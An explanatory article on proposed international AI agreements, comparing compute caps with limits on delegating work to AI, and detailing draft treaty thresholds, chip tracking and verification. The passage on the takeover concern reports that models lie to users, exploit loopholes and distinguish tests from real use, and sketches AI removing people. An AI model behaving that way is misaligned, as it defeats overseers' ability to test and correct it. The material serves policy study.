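# International agreements on AI compute and international agreements on AI's role in economies and states

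## The two dangers and the two kinds of agreement

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) could limit how powerful AI systems become, or how much of the work of economies, governments and armed forces people hand over to them. Researchers who want to limit the systems' power mostly fear an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems seize control from people against their will, either fast or after a period of deception. Limits on handing over work address a slower danger, *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI replaces them there, without any AI seizing power. Takeover is much better known. In October 2026, the CBS News report *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* still presented gradual disempowerment to general readers as a new idea.

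### Training, inference and compute

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. *Training* is the process that sets or changes them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts worked on, developers first run the model through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model gets things wrong. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding it for answers that people prefer or for correct mathematics.

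*Inference* is running a finished model, as when a chatbot plans a trip for someone. The model uses what it learned in training, and its weights don't change. Inference used to matter less for what a model could do, but "reasoning" models now work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that capability gains since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during inference. A limit on pre-training alone would miss those gains.

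*Compute* is the computing power that specialized chips supply for training and inference. To add up chips of different makes and speeds, analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents*, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

The size of a training run is measured in arithmetic operations, or *FLOP*. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the summary of the safety report on the legal blog Inside Privacy. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40 percent of that rate, one chip would need almost 8,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, and 30,000 chips would need a little over three months. The FLOP count is only a rough guide to a model's ability, because *algorithmic progress*, the improvement of methods over time, allows the same capability to be reached with less compute.

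### The takeover concern

The fear of a takeover centers on *superintelligence*, meaning AI substantially better than people at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) traces the danger to how models are trained. Training, rather than line-by-line programming, determines a model's behavior by setting hundreds of billions of weights or more. Nobody can tell from these weights why the model made a particular choice, or edit them to give it a particular goal. Models are also getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks, and they sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their instructions despite their developers' efforts. A far more capable system with its own goals might remove people deliberately, for example to stop them from building a rival AI, or destroy them as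 a side effect of pursuing something else. Once AI systems can do AI research themselves, Scher and colleagues expect that the step to substantially superhuman systems might take only months or a few years.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit at the pessimistic end of the field. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the institute's view that human extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like present methods. Most researchers would not go that far. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. A 10 percent chance of such an outcome is still high, and the case for a halt does not require MIRI's higher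 estimate.

Some evidence supports including a "period of deception" in the definition of takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so developers might fail to detect a dangerous capability before release. The report uses the term "loss of control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes its definition, which covers any case where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This is broader than takeover because it includes cases where people lost control without an AI system taking it.

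### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025, and a peer-reviewed version came out the same year as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their civilization even if developers learn to build AI that faithfully does what its operators ask, the very thing that people who worry about takeover most want.

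The argument begins with the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, through voting and consumer choice for example, but that much of the reason is that they need people. Firms need workers, and customers with wages to spend. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to make it and pass it on. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He said Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the most effective way to produce growth.

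AI weakens that need by offering a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role. Economists usually reply that there is always more valuable work to do, and that comparative advantage (the gain from each party doing what it is relatively best at) will keep people employable at some wage. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but argues that employing someone costs more than the wage. Employers would not want twelve-year-olds even for a dollar an hour, because they are unreliable and need watching, and adults would look much the same once machines were good enough. A hospital that put a human surgeon in charge of an operation would seem reckless. This argument is more convincing for surgery than for work where mistakes do little harm, and Duvenaud's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought that mass unemployment might take quite a while to arrive even if the reasoning is right.

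Once these systems no longer need people, each can drift away from serving them. A company has less reason to please households whose wages are disappearing. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens a say. Culture is the hardest case to picture, and Duvenaud's example is clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it, and producers know what they are making, but a producer who switches to something better loses the audience. Giving every viewer and producer an obedient AI would not change that incentive.

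Drift in one system also causes drift in the others. Laws and customs may not protect people's place in the economy, because the companies that profit from replacing people will use the proceeds to influence law and public opinion in favor of more replacement, which brings in more money to spend on influence. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a short profile of the problem, describes how this might happen. In its scenario, the first firms and politicians to rely on AI win, so their competitors copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI's strategy and the share price plummets. Government officials discover that they no longer understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them successfully.

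People might notice the danger and stop, and they would have AI advisers to help them, which Duvenaud called the biggest reason for hope. Duvenaud also gave two reasons for doubt. First, people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as with the First World War. Second, governments may keep fully obedient AI for themselves and refuse to let citizens use AI that could organize an effective protest against them.

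Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* from *absolute* disempowerment. People are relatively disempowered when their share of influence shrinks, even if their lives keep improving. They may be richer than anyone today and still have almost no effect on what the economy makes or where it is going. Absolute disempowerment is worse because people lose the means to look after themselves, for example when AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. They may then struggle to secure basic necessities in a world of enormous wealth. The distinction matters for policy because people's incomes can rise while they lose influence, and without influence they stay comfortable only as long as the systems around them keep providing for them.

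Relative disempowerment is also hard to measure. Some of the co-authors are trying to build an index of it, and Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the obvious indicators are ambiguous. For example, someone who makes better decisions with AI advice has gained power, at least at first. Even the human share of national income could mislead, since people may come to disagree politically about who counts as human.

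Nobody can say with much confidence how likely any of this is. 80,000 Hours describes itself as very uncertain. Its reasons for doubt are that well-behaved AI may solve the problem by default and that some people think a future controlled by AI could be good. Researchers also disagree about whether gradual disempowerment is a separate danger from takeover, although *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, treats them as a separate class. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is some gradual disempowerment, perhaps until much of the military runs on AI, followed by a coup or some other fast loss of control.

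### Why one country cannot solve this alone

A single country could try to preserve its people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest rules that require human oversight, progressive taxes on revenue from AI, and cultural norms that support human agency. All of these give up some of AI's benefits, and the more they give up, the stronger the incentive to get around them. If one state forgoes the benefits and its rivals do not, the strongest economies may end up in the states whose people are most disempowered. Duvenaud made the same point about politics in the 80,000 Hours interview, saying that states that allow people to participate meaningfully will probably be at a competitive disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want international coordination, because a country can protect its people's influence at home and lose its own influence abroad as a result. The case for a ban on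 superintelligence rests on a different worry, that one reckless developer endangers everyone.

The same pressure works against any agreement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes a scenario in which national leaders recognize the danger and sign several agreements to limit automation, but the agreements fail because any country that cheats captures the markets of those that comply. The scenario is hypothetical, and it assumes the size of the gain from cheating rather than estimating it. At a 2025 conference that Duvenaud helped organize, one speaker argued that competition between states limits how much they can spend on their citizens' welfare. Another participant countered with a game-theoretic model in which two rival powers reach a stable equilibrium while still spending heavily on welfare. If the result carries over to real states, which is far from certain, the number of serious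 competitors could matter a good deal.

Kulveit and colleagues do not think coordinated limits would be enough, because they regard limits on AI's influence as mostly stopgaps that hold back the pressure to replace people without removing it. In the time gained, they would like to see stronger democratic processes, AI delegates that represent people's interests and can still compete, and research on keeping whole societies, rather than single AI systems, in line with what people want. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, they concede that no one has a concrete, plausible plan.

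### Compute agreements and integration agreements

A *compute agreement* is an international agreement that limits AI development through training compute, model capabilities or related research. It addresses the takeover danger directly because it aims to keep anyone from building a superintelligence that could seize power. MIRI's *Summary: AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2026) lists what the parties to an enforceable pause would have to settle: which activities are allowed, how they check on each other (*verification*), and what happens after a violation. Verification relies heavily on chips here, because frontier training needs thousands of them and they are expensive and specialized. For example, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues caps the FLOP in a training run and requires tracking of the chips that could be used to exceed the cap.

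Agreements can also set other kinds of limits. A *capability limit* depends on what a model can do, regardless of how much compute was used to build it. Limits on research are meant to slow algorithmic progress, which would otherwise let developers do more and more with the compute a fixed cap allows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on large pre-training runs, but it warns that their size is only sometimes a proxy for risk and that agreements may later have to cover post-training and inference too.

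An *integration agreement* is an international agreement that limits *delegation* to AI in economies, governments or armed forces. Delegation means giving an AI system a task or decision that an official, soldier or worker used to handle. Parties might promise, for example, that a human official will decide every asylum claim or that an industry will automate no faster than an agreed pace. A party could break such a promise by using a mediocre model widely, but not merely by having a brilliant model that it doesn't use.

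The supporters of the two kinds of agreement overlap. According to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, David Krueger, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, now campaigns for "enforceable, international limits on AI capabilities". He has also suggested that the surest way to stop the race would be to stop making advanced AI chips. MIRI counts time to adapt to labor disruption among the benefits of a moratorium.

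A country can comply with either agreement while breaking the other. A ministry where 4,000 people decide pension claims could dismiss nearly all of them and install a model that has been on the market for two years. Its chips would only do inference, and Scher and colleagues deliberately preserve access to existing AI applications, so an inspector who examined every chip in the country would find no violation of the training limit. Yet the state would no longer need the judgment of several thousand people who used to decide whether citizens received pensions. Alternatively, the ministry could keep all 4,000 people while a secret project elsewhere in the country trains a model far above the agreed FLOP limit. An inspector of the integration agreement could visit the ministry, read the case files, confirm that people made the decisions, and find no violation.

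## Limits on training compute and how they would be checked

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published what is still the most detailed draft of a compute agreement. Each of its fifteen articles has notes that explain the choices made and name the older treaties it draws on. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and admit that the United States and China are not yet worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. The draft is still worth reading closely because it has enough figures and deadlines for a reader to test whether its parts fit together.

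### What the draft would ban

Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could do smaller ones freely. The limit for post-training would be lower, at 10^23 FLOP, and is aimed mainly at models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. No treaty could recall the downloaded copies, so Scher and colleagues try only to limit how much people can improve them.

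A developer planning a medium-sized run would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site. The run could use only techniques on an approved list. If the model began to show worrying abilities, the agreement's technical body could pause the run. The same body could exempt uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even from the 10^24 ban.

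Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Their draft instead limits the number of operations used in training, which is easy to count. It treats any unauthorized development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove what the developer intended.

The hardware rule would require members to place every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university lab owns. Owners would keep their chips and could continue running existing models. A large commercial data center would normally stay where it is and receive inspectors, while a lab with 40 chips might have to move them to a shared facility and use them remotely.

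The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would let developers train more capable models without exceeding the cap. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training across many sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would sort this work into research that may continue under monitoring and research that members must prohibit. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal.

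Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea." Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. It is still unsettled whether this is compatible with the American right to free speech. In 1979 the government brought a case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped it before the Supreme Court could rule. AI researchers would probably challenge similar restrictions on their work in court, and far more of them work in private companies than nuclear scientists did in 1946.

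An Executive Council would govern the agreement by consensus. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and either could veto the technical body's actions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold for thirty days without asking the council. Other countries could join the agreement and take part in reviews, but would have no vote unless the council admitted them.

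Countries that stayed out would get no AI chips or chipmaking machines from members, though they could still rent computing time on monitored chips. If any state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. They would have to say publicly what they were attacking and when they would stop, and they could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Scher and colleagues base this on the right to self-defense in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. The article allows self-defense if an armed attack occurs, so many governments would deny that it covers a strike on a computing site. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters first.

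MIRI doesn't expect governments to accept all this at once. Its May 2026 summary of the draft outlines steps the two countries could take, starting with a promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later they would warn each other of large training runs, and they would negotiate binding limits while testing the inspection methods together.

### What the numbers allow

A rule of thumb gives the size of a training run:

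FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the weights. So a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times what the draft allows. The developer could stay within the limit by stopping after 2.4 trillion tokens, or by training a model with 11 billion parameters on all the text.

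Scher and colleagues put the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so it would also have been illegal. They deliberately set the ban below the 2025 frontier because they expect methods to improve before any agreement takes effect. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then be more capable than one trained with the same compute when they wrote.

The 16-chip limit has to fit these thresholds because nobody would monitor clusters below it. Sixteen H100s at 50% utilization perform about 8 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, the owner of a small cluster could pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP unnoticed in about two weeks, but would need four years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP. Training the 70-billion-parameter model would take 25 years. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast.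 Their times are therefore half as long, 7.3 days to the monitoring threshold and two years to the ban, which is a much less comfortable margin.

Other proposals set much higher thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight texts on AI agreements and finds that four specify thresholds. These are the draft by Scher and colleagues and three texts from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. Two of the four also limit hardware speed in operations per second, which the table converts into approximate numbers of H100s.

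| Proposal | Training banned above | Training monitored or licensed above | Hardware monitored or licensed above | Hardware banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s | no limit given |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no limit given | no limit given | no limit given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
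| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |

The strictest proposed ban applies at 10^24 FLOP and the loosest at 10^27, a thousandfold difference. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, so the loosest ban would still have let developers train larger models, while the strictest would have outlawed all frontier training.

Part of the disagreement is about how much capability is dangerous, which nobody knows. Where the limit is set also affects how hard the inspectors' job is. The next table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the compute limit in each ban, again assuming 16-bit arithmetic and half the capacity in use.

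| Cluster size | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| 100 H100s | 8 months | 630 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 23 days | 63 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 2 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 6 hours | 8 months |

A lower threshold gives more protection against a dangerous model but is much harder to enforce. If training runs were banned above 10^27 FLOP, inspectors could concentrate on sites with tens of thousands of chips, but at 10^24 FLOP they would also have to find clusters of a few hundred.

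### Following the chips

Checking would start at the factory, because very few companies can make AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces nearly all of the most advanced processors, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need. Under the draft, monitors would follow each new chip through testing and packaging to a declared data center. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

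Taiwan's legal position is awkward, but nuclear inspections offer a model. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement that includes the United States. China's growing chip industry is a harder problem because it gives one of the two leading members its own supply of chips. Even so, Barnett (2026), a co-author of the draft, considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold (*The Closing Window*).

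Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organization, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, but roughly a million chips would still be unaccounted for. Epoch AI had also located only 15 percent of the chips, although it had looked just for large facilities. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

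Scher and colleagues want governments to find existing clusters by requiring owners to report them and checking the reports against sales records. Governments could also pay people to hand chips over, and police could pose as buyers to catch illegal sellers. Tracking only new chips and letting the old ones become obsolete would be simpler, but Scher and colleagues reject this because a hidden cluster with enough chips for a forbidden run is dangerous, however small its share of the world's total.

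Satellites can help find the largest sites. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that is unusually big for the building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators can still find most sites of this size, but that the outward signs quickly become harder to spot at smaller sites. They cannot rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. This satellite estimate comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

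The times in the table show that this leaves a serious gap. A site with 1,000 chips could pass the threshold for the draft's ban in under a month, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could find such a site. They expect sites with fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. The draft gives members 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but in an appendix they expect registration of the smallest of these to miss that deadline and take until the second year.

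Once a site is known, inspectors can count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this as possible immediately, provided the host country lets the inspectors in. Chips might eventually report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in a chip's answers would show roughly where it was. But the chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and someone who extracted that key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

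*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on location, buyers and use that could be in place within about a year. Avellar and Grunewald designed these checks for US export controls and suggest that they could also help monitor an international agreement. An agreement needs stronger security, because a government that wants to cheat has more resources than smugglers and can take its own chips apart at leisure. Scher and colleagues expect protection against capable states to take another two to five years to develop.

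The draft provides *challenge inspections* for undeclared sites. A member that receives one must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and no member has to accept more than 20 a year. However, the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no such veto, though none has ever requested a challenge inspection under it. The draft partly makes up for the veto by letting both powers run intelligence operations against each other and giving them everything the technical body learns. Using the veto would also look very suspicious, but the other side would still be unable to inspect the site.

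### Telling training from inference

Because the draft lets people keep using existing models, inspectors have to know what the chips are doing, not just whether they are switched on.

One method limits how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data to keep their weights in step, while chips that only answer users send out little more than text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a slow one to the outside. This needs only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors never see the owner's code. But 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months, so the draft's ban would require smaller groups. Training methods that need less communication also weaken the approach. *Toward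 a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which includes such limits among its measures, calls their usefulness "increasingly questionable."

Inspectors could also do *compute accounting*. The owner would declare what every chip did, and inspectors would verify a sample of these declarations to check that too few chip-hours remained for a forbidden run. To verify a job, inspectors would repeat part of it on other chips and compare the results. They would have to do this in a data center that both sides trust not to leak the code or the weights, and no such data center exists yet. If the compute limit were low, the accounts would also have to be very exact. At a site with 10,000 H100s, unexplained activity of 5 percent would equal the capacity of 500 chips, enough to pass 10^24 FLOP in about six weeks. The same error would hardly matter under a ban at 10^27 FLOP.

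Sensors might provide an independent check on the owner's declarations. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current that feeds an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. The recordings cover training, inference, unrelated work, and training hidden within declared inference. This is the right kind of test, but results from a single instrumented chip may not hold for a data center whose owner has months to disguise the signal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes classifying work from power use alone as difficult when a state is trying to deceive the inspectors, and suggests that temporary access to the code would help.

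Engineers have proposed more thorough devices, such as a secured processor beside each AI chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how to record all the data that enters and leaves a cluster without needing a processor that both sides trust. It leaves open how inspectors would judge whether the declared work is allowed.

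In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) sort the ways to verify compliance into six layers. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors for things such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence services and interviews with staff. They argue that a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would cover each other's faults. Whistleblower programs are ready now, but a state could probably get around the technical layers fairly easily until engineers have done much more work on them. A year later, Barnett wrote that chip monitoring still needed to move beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

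If governments signed the draft tomorrow, inspectors would have to live at the data centers, with cameras and access to records. Where that was not enough, the draft would require owners to switch the chips off, which inspectors can verify with great confidence. But this would take away the everyday AI services that the draft tries to preserve.

### Finding forbidden research

Research is harder to detect than training because it needs so little equipment. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher, the draft's lead author, cites an estimate that about half the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, an amount he calls effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need a larger cluster to learn which ones were worth pursuing.

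The researchers are easier to watch. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter for frontier AI development. His catalog of 28 methods includes regular interviews with them, permanent auditors at AI companies and automatic review of the companies' code. Permanent auditors have a precedent in the resident inspectors that the United States has kept at its nuclear power plants since 1978.

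Whistleblowers could report secret projects that no inspector knows about. The draft would offer them and their families asylum, and Scher would consider paying them. He points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues are less sure how well whistleblowing would work, since it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A government could choose its staff carefully, but a project large enough to train a frontier model would need technicians, suppliers and builders as well as researchers.

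Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, mainly because most people and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative. It seems plausible for companies and universities, but much less so for a government that has decided to cheat and can protect its researchers from prosecution. Progress might also fall less than effort if a few good researchers produce more than their share of it.

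Automation could undo much of this. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Copies of a model are far easier to hide than a team of scientists, and they will not defect. But a government could monitor AI systems much more closely than would be acceptable with people.

### Objections and replies

The best-known technical objection is that training may soon no longer need large data centers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) found that clusters within the draft's size limit could together exceed the amount of training compute it allows, and recommends limits on their memory, a chip registry and whistleblower programs. Scher and colleagues include a memory limit in their definition of a cluster for this reason, and would ban research on distributed methods. Barnett adds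 that governments could lower the 16-chip limit, though this would require more intrusive searches.

Some skeptics think this would be futile. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller's argument that AI compute is just distributed computing, so controlling it would require controlling computers in general. If distributed training keeps improving, outsiders might no longer be able to detect frontier training runs within a decade. This is a strong argument against relying on the size of data centers. It is a weaker argument against tracking chips, since a distributed run still needs many chips and usually wastes some of their capacity. But it means the draft depends on its research ban, which is the part inspectors are least able to check.

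Inspections could also expose secrets. Companies would have to show training code to foreign officials, and armed forces have AI chips in places where foreigners are not welcome. Scher and colleagues propose to stop inspectors from taking data out of a facility and to log their access to it. Sensitive sites would rely more on automatic monitoring and admit fewer foreigners. But automatic monitoring does not work yet, so military sites would be the last that anyone could check properly. Barnett replies that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust, and that leaders who feared a catastrophe might do so again.

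The systems that check compliance could also help a government watch its citizens. Baker and colleagues want to limit verification to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Scher and colleagues accept that tracking researchers and centralizing chips carries a risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think a superintelligence controlled by a few people would be worse. Someone who considers superintelligence unlikely or far off has less reason to accept that risk.

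Another criticism is that the draft leaves millions of AI chips in working order. A government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP the same day, although building a superintelligence would presumably take much more. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give other countries perhaps a decade to respond. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips because existing AI is useful, and they rely on fast detection and the threat of force. They mention switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, but left these out of the draft.

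The hardest problem would arise if someone trained a dangerous model before the agreement began. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Its weights fit on ordinary storage, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Governments would therefore have to control inference as well as training, down to very small clusters. The draft by Scher and colleagues places no controls on inference because, in August 2025, they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up work on superintelligence much. That judgment is more than a year old, and Barnett now warns that AI companies are racing to build models that can do AI research.

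## Limits on what models can do

A cap on training compute limits what models can do only indirectly. The cap stays fixed while researchers find ways to get more capability from each operation, so a model too capable to build under the cap today may be legal to build a few years later.

### How a compute cap erodes

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Anson Ho and colleagues later put the gain at about sixfold a year, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). If the yearly factor is g, the compute needed falls a hundredfold, from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, after t years:

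t = ln 100 / ln g

If training efficiency improves threefold a year, then after 4.2 years a developer could match a model trained at the draft treaty's compute limit with a run below its monitoring threshold, without seeking approval. At sixfold a year, this would take 2.6 years.

The effect on small clusters is just as large. The table shows how long an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today, again assuming 16-bit arithmetic and that half the cluster's capacity is in use.

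| Years of further research | Training time if compute needs fall threefold a year | Training time if they fall sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 1 | 16 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 6 weeks |
| 3 | 8 weeks | 1 week |
| 5 | 6 days | 4.5 hours |

Both rates come from years when researchers could freely test ideas on large clusters, and the draft's research ban would presumably slow them. But the rates are averages, so they don't show sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, by itself cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, around two years of progress at once.

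Governments could lower the cap every year to compensate. After 4.2 years at the threefold rate, the ban would have to start at 10^22 FLOP and monitoring at 10^20 FLOP. A single H100 performs 10^20 FLOP in a little over two days. Scher and colleagues expect that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

The loosest proposed caps are already out of date. Two of the treaty proposals set a ban at 10^27 FLOP, which would not have stopped most of the Claude models released in 2026. Anthropic disclosed that December that it had trained most of them with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many with far less. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, discussed the reasons in an essay that month. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run, according to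 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the essay. California and New York use that threshold to decide which models their AI safety laws cover, and Anthropic has been asking for 10^25 instead since June.

Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. So the number of chips a developer owns may remain a useful measure even if the size of its largest training run does not.

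### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability limit would avoid the erosion because it would apply to the ability itself, however little compute went into it. Some developers already set such limits for themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, they name in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons, and then test whether their models have those abilities. In one kind of test, novices work through a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, with and without access to the model, and the testers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

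A treaty could adopt a threshold of this sort, but a model's abilities are so hard to predict that its developer may learn the model is over the limit only once it exists and someone could steal or copy it. Scher and colleagues therefore want development to stop well before models become dangerous.

The result also depends on how much effort the testers make. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives separate forecasts for AI agents with low and high "elicitation", meaning the effort that goes into prompts, tools and the software around the model. The difference matters most when outsiders do the testing. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on Anthropic's 2024 release of that model, warned that an evaluator with shallow access could miss dangerous abilities that users, with more time and better techniques, would later find. A treaty would have to specify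 how much effort a fair test requires, and that standard would become outdated as techniques improved.

General exams have a different weakness: models eventually score close to the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a test published in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 percent, and a limit set higher than that would never have stopped any model.

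The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to solve this by putting many benchmarks on one scale, so that harder tests can replace those that models have maxed out. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. The best models have gained about 16.6 points a year on the index, so the range covers about five months of progress. If a treaty had set its limit at 155, the two sides could have disagreed in good faith about whether this model was legal.

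### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suggested a much simpler measurement. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

During pre-training, a language model learns to assign probabilities to the next token. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of N tokens, with p₁ the probability given to the first token, p₂ to the second and so on:

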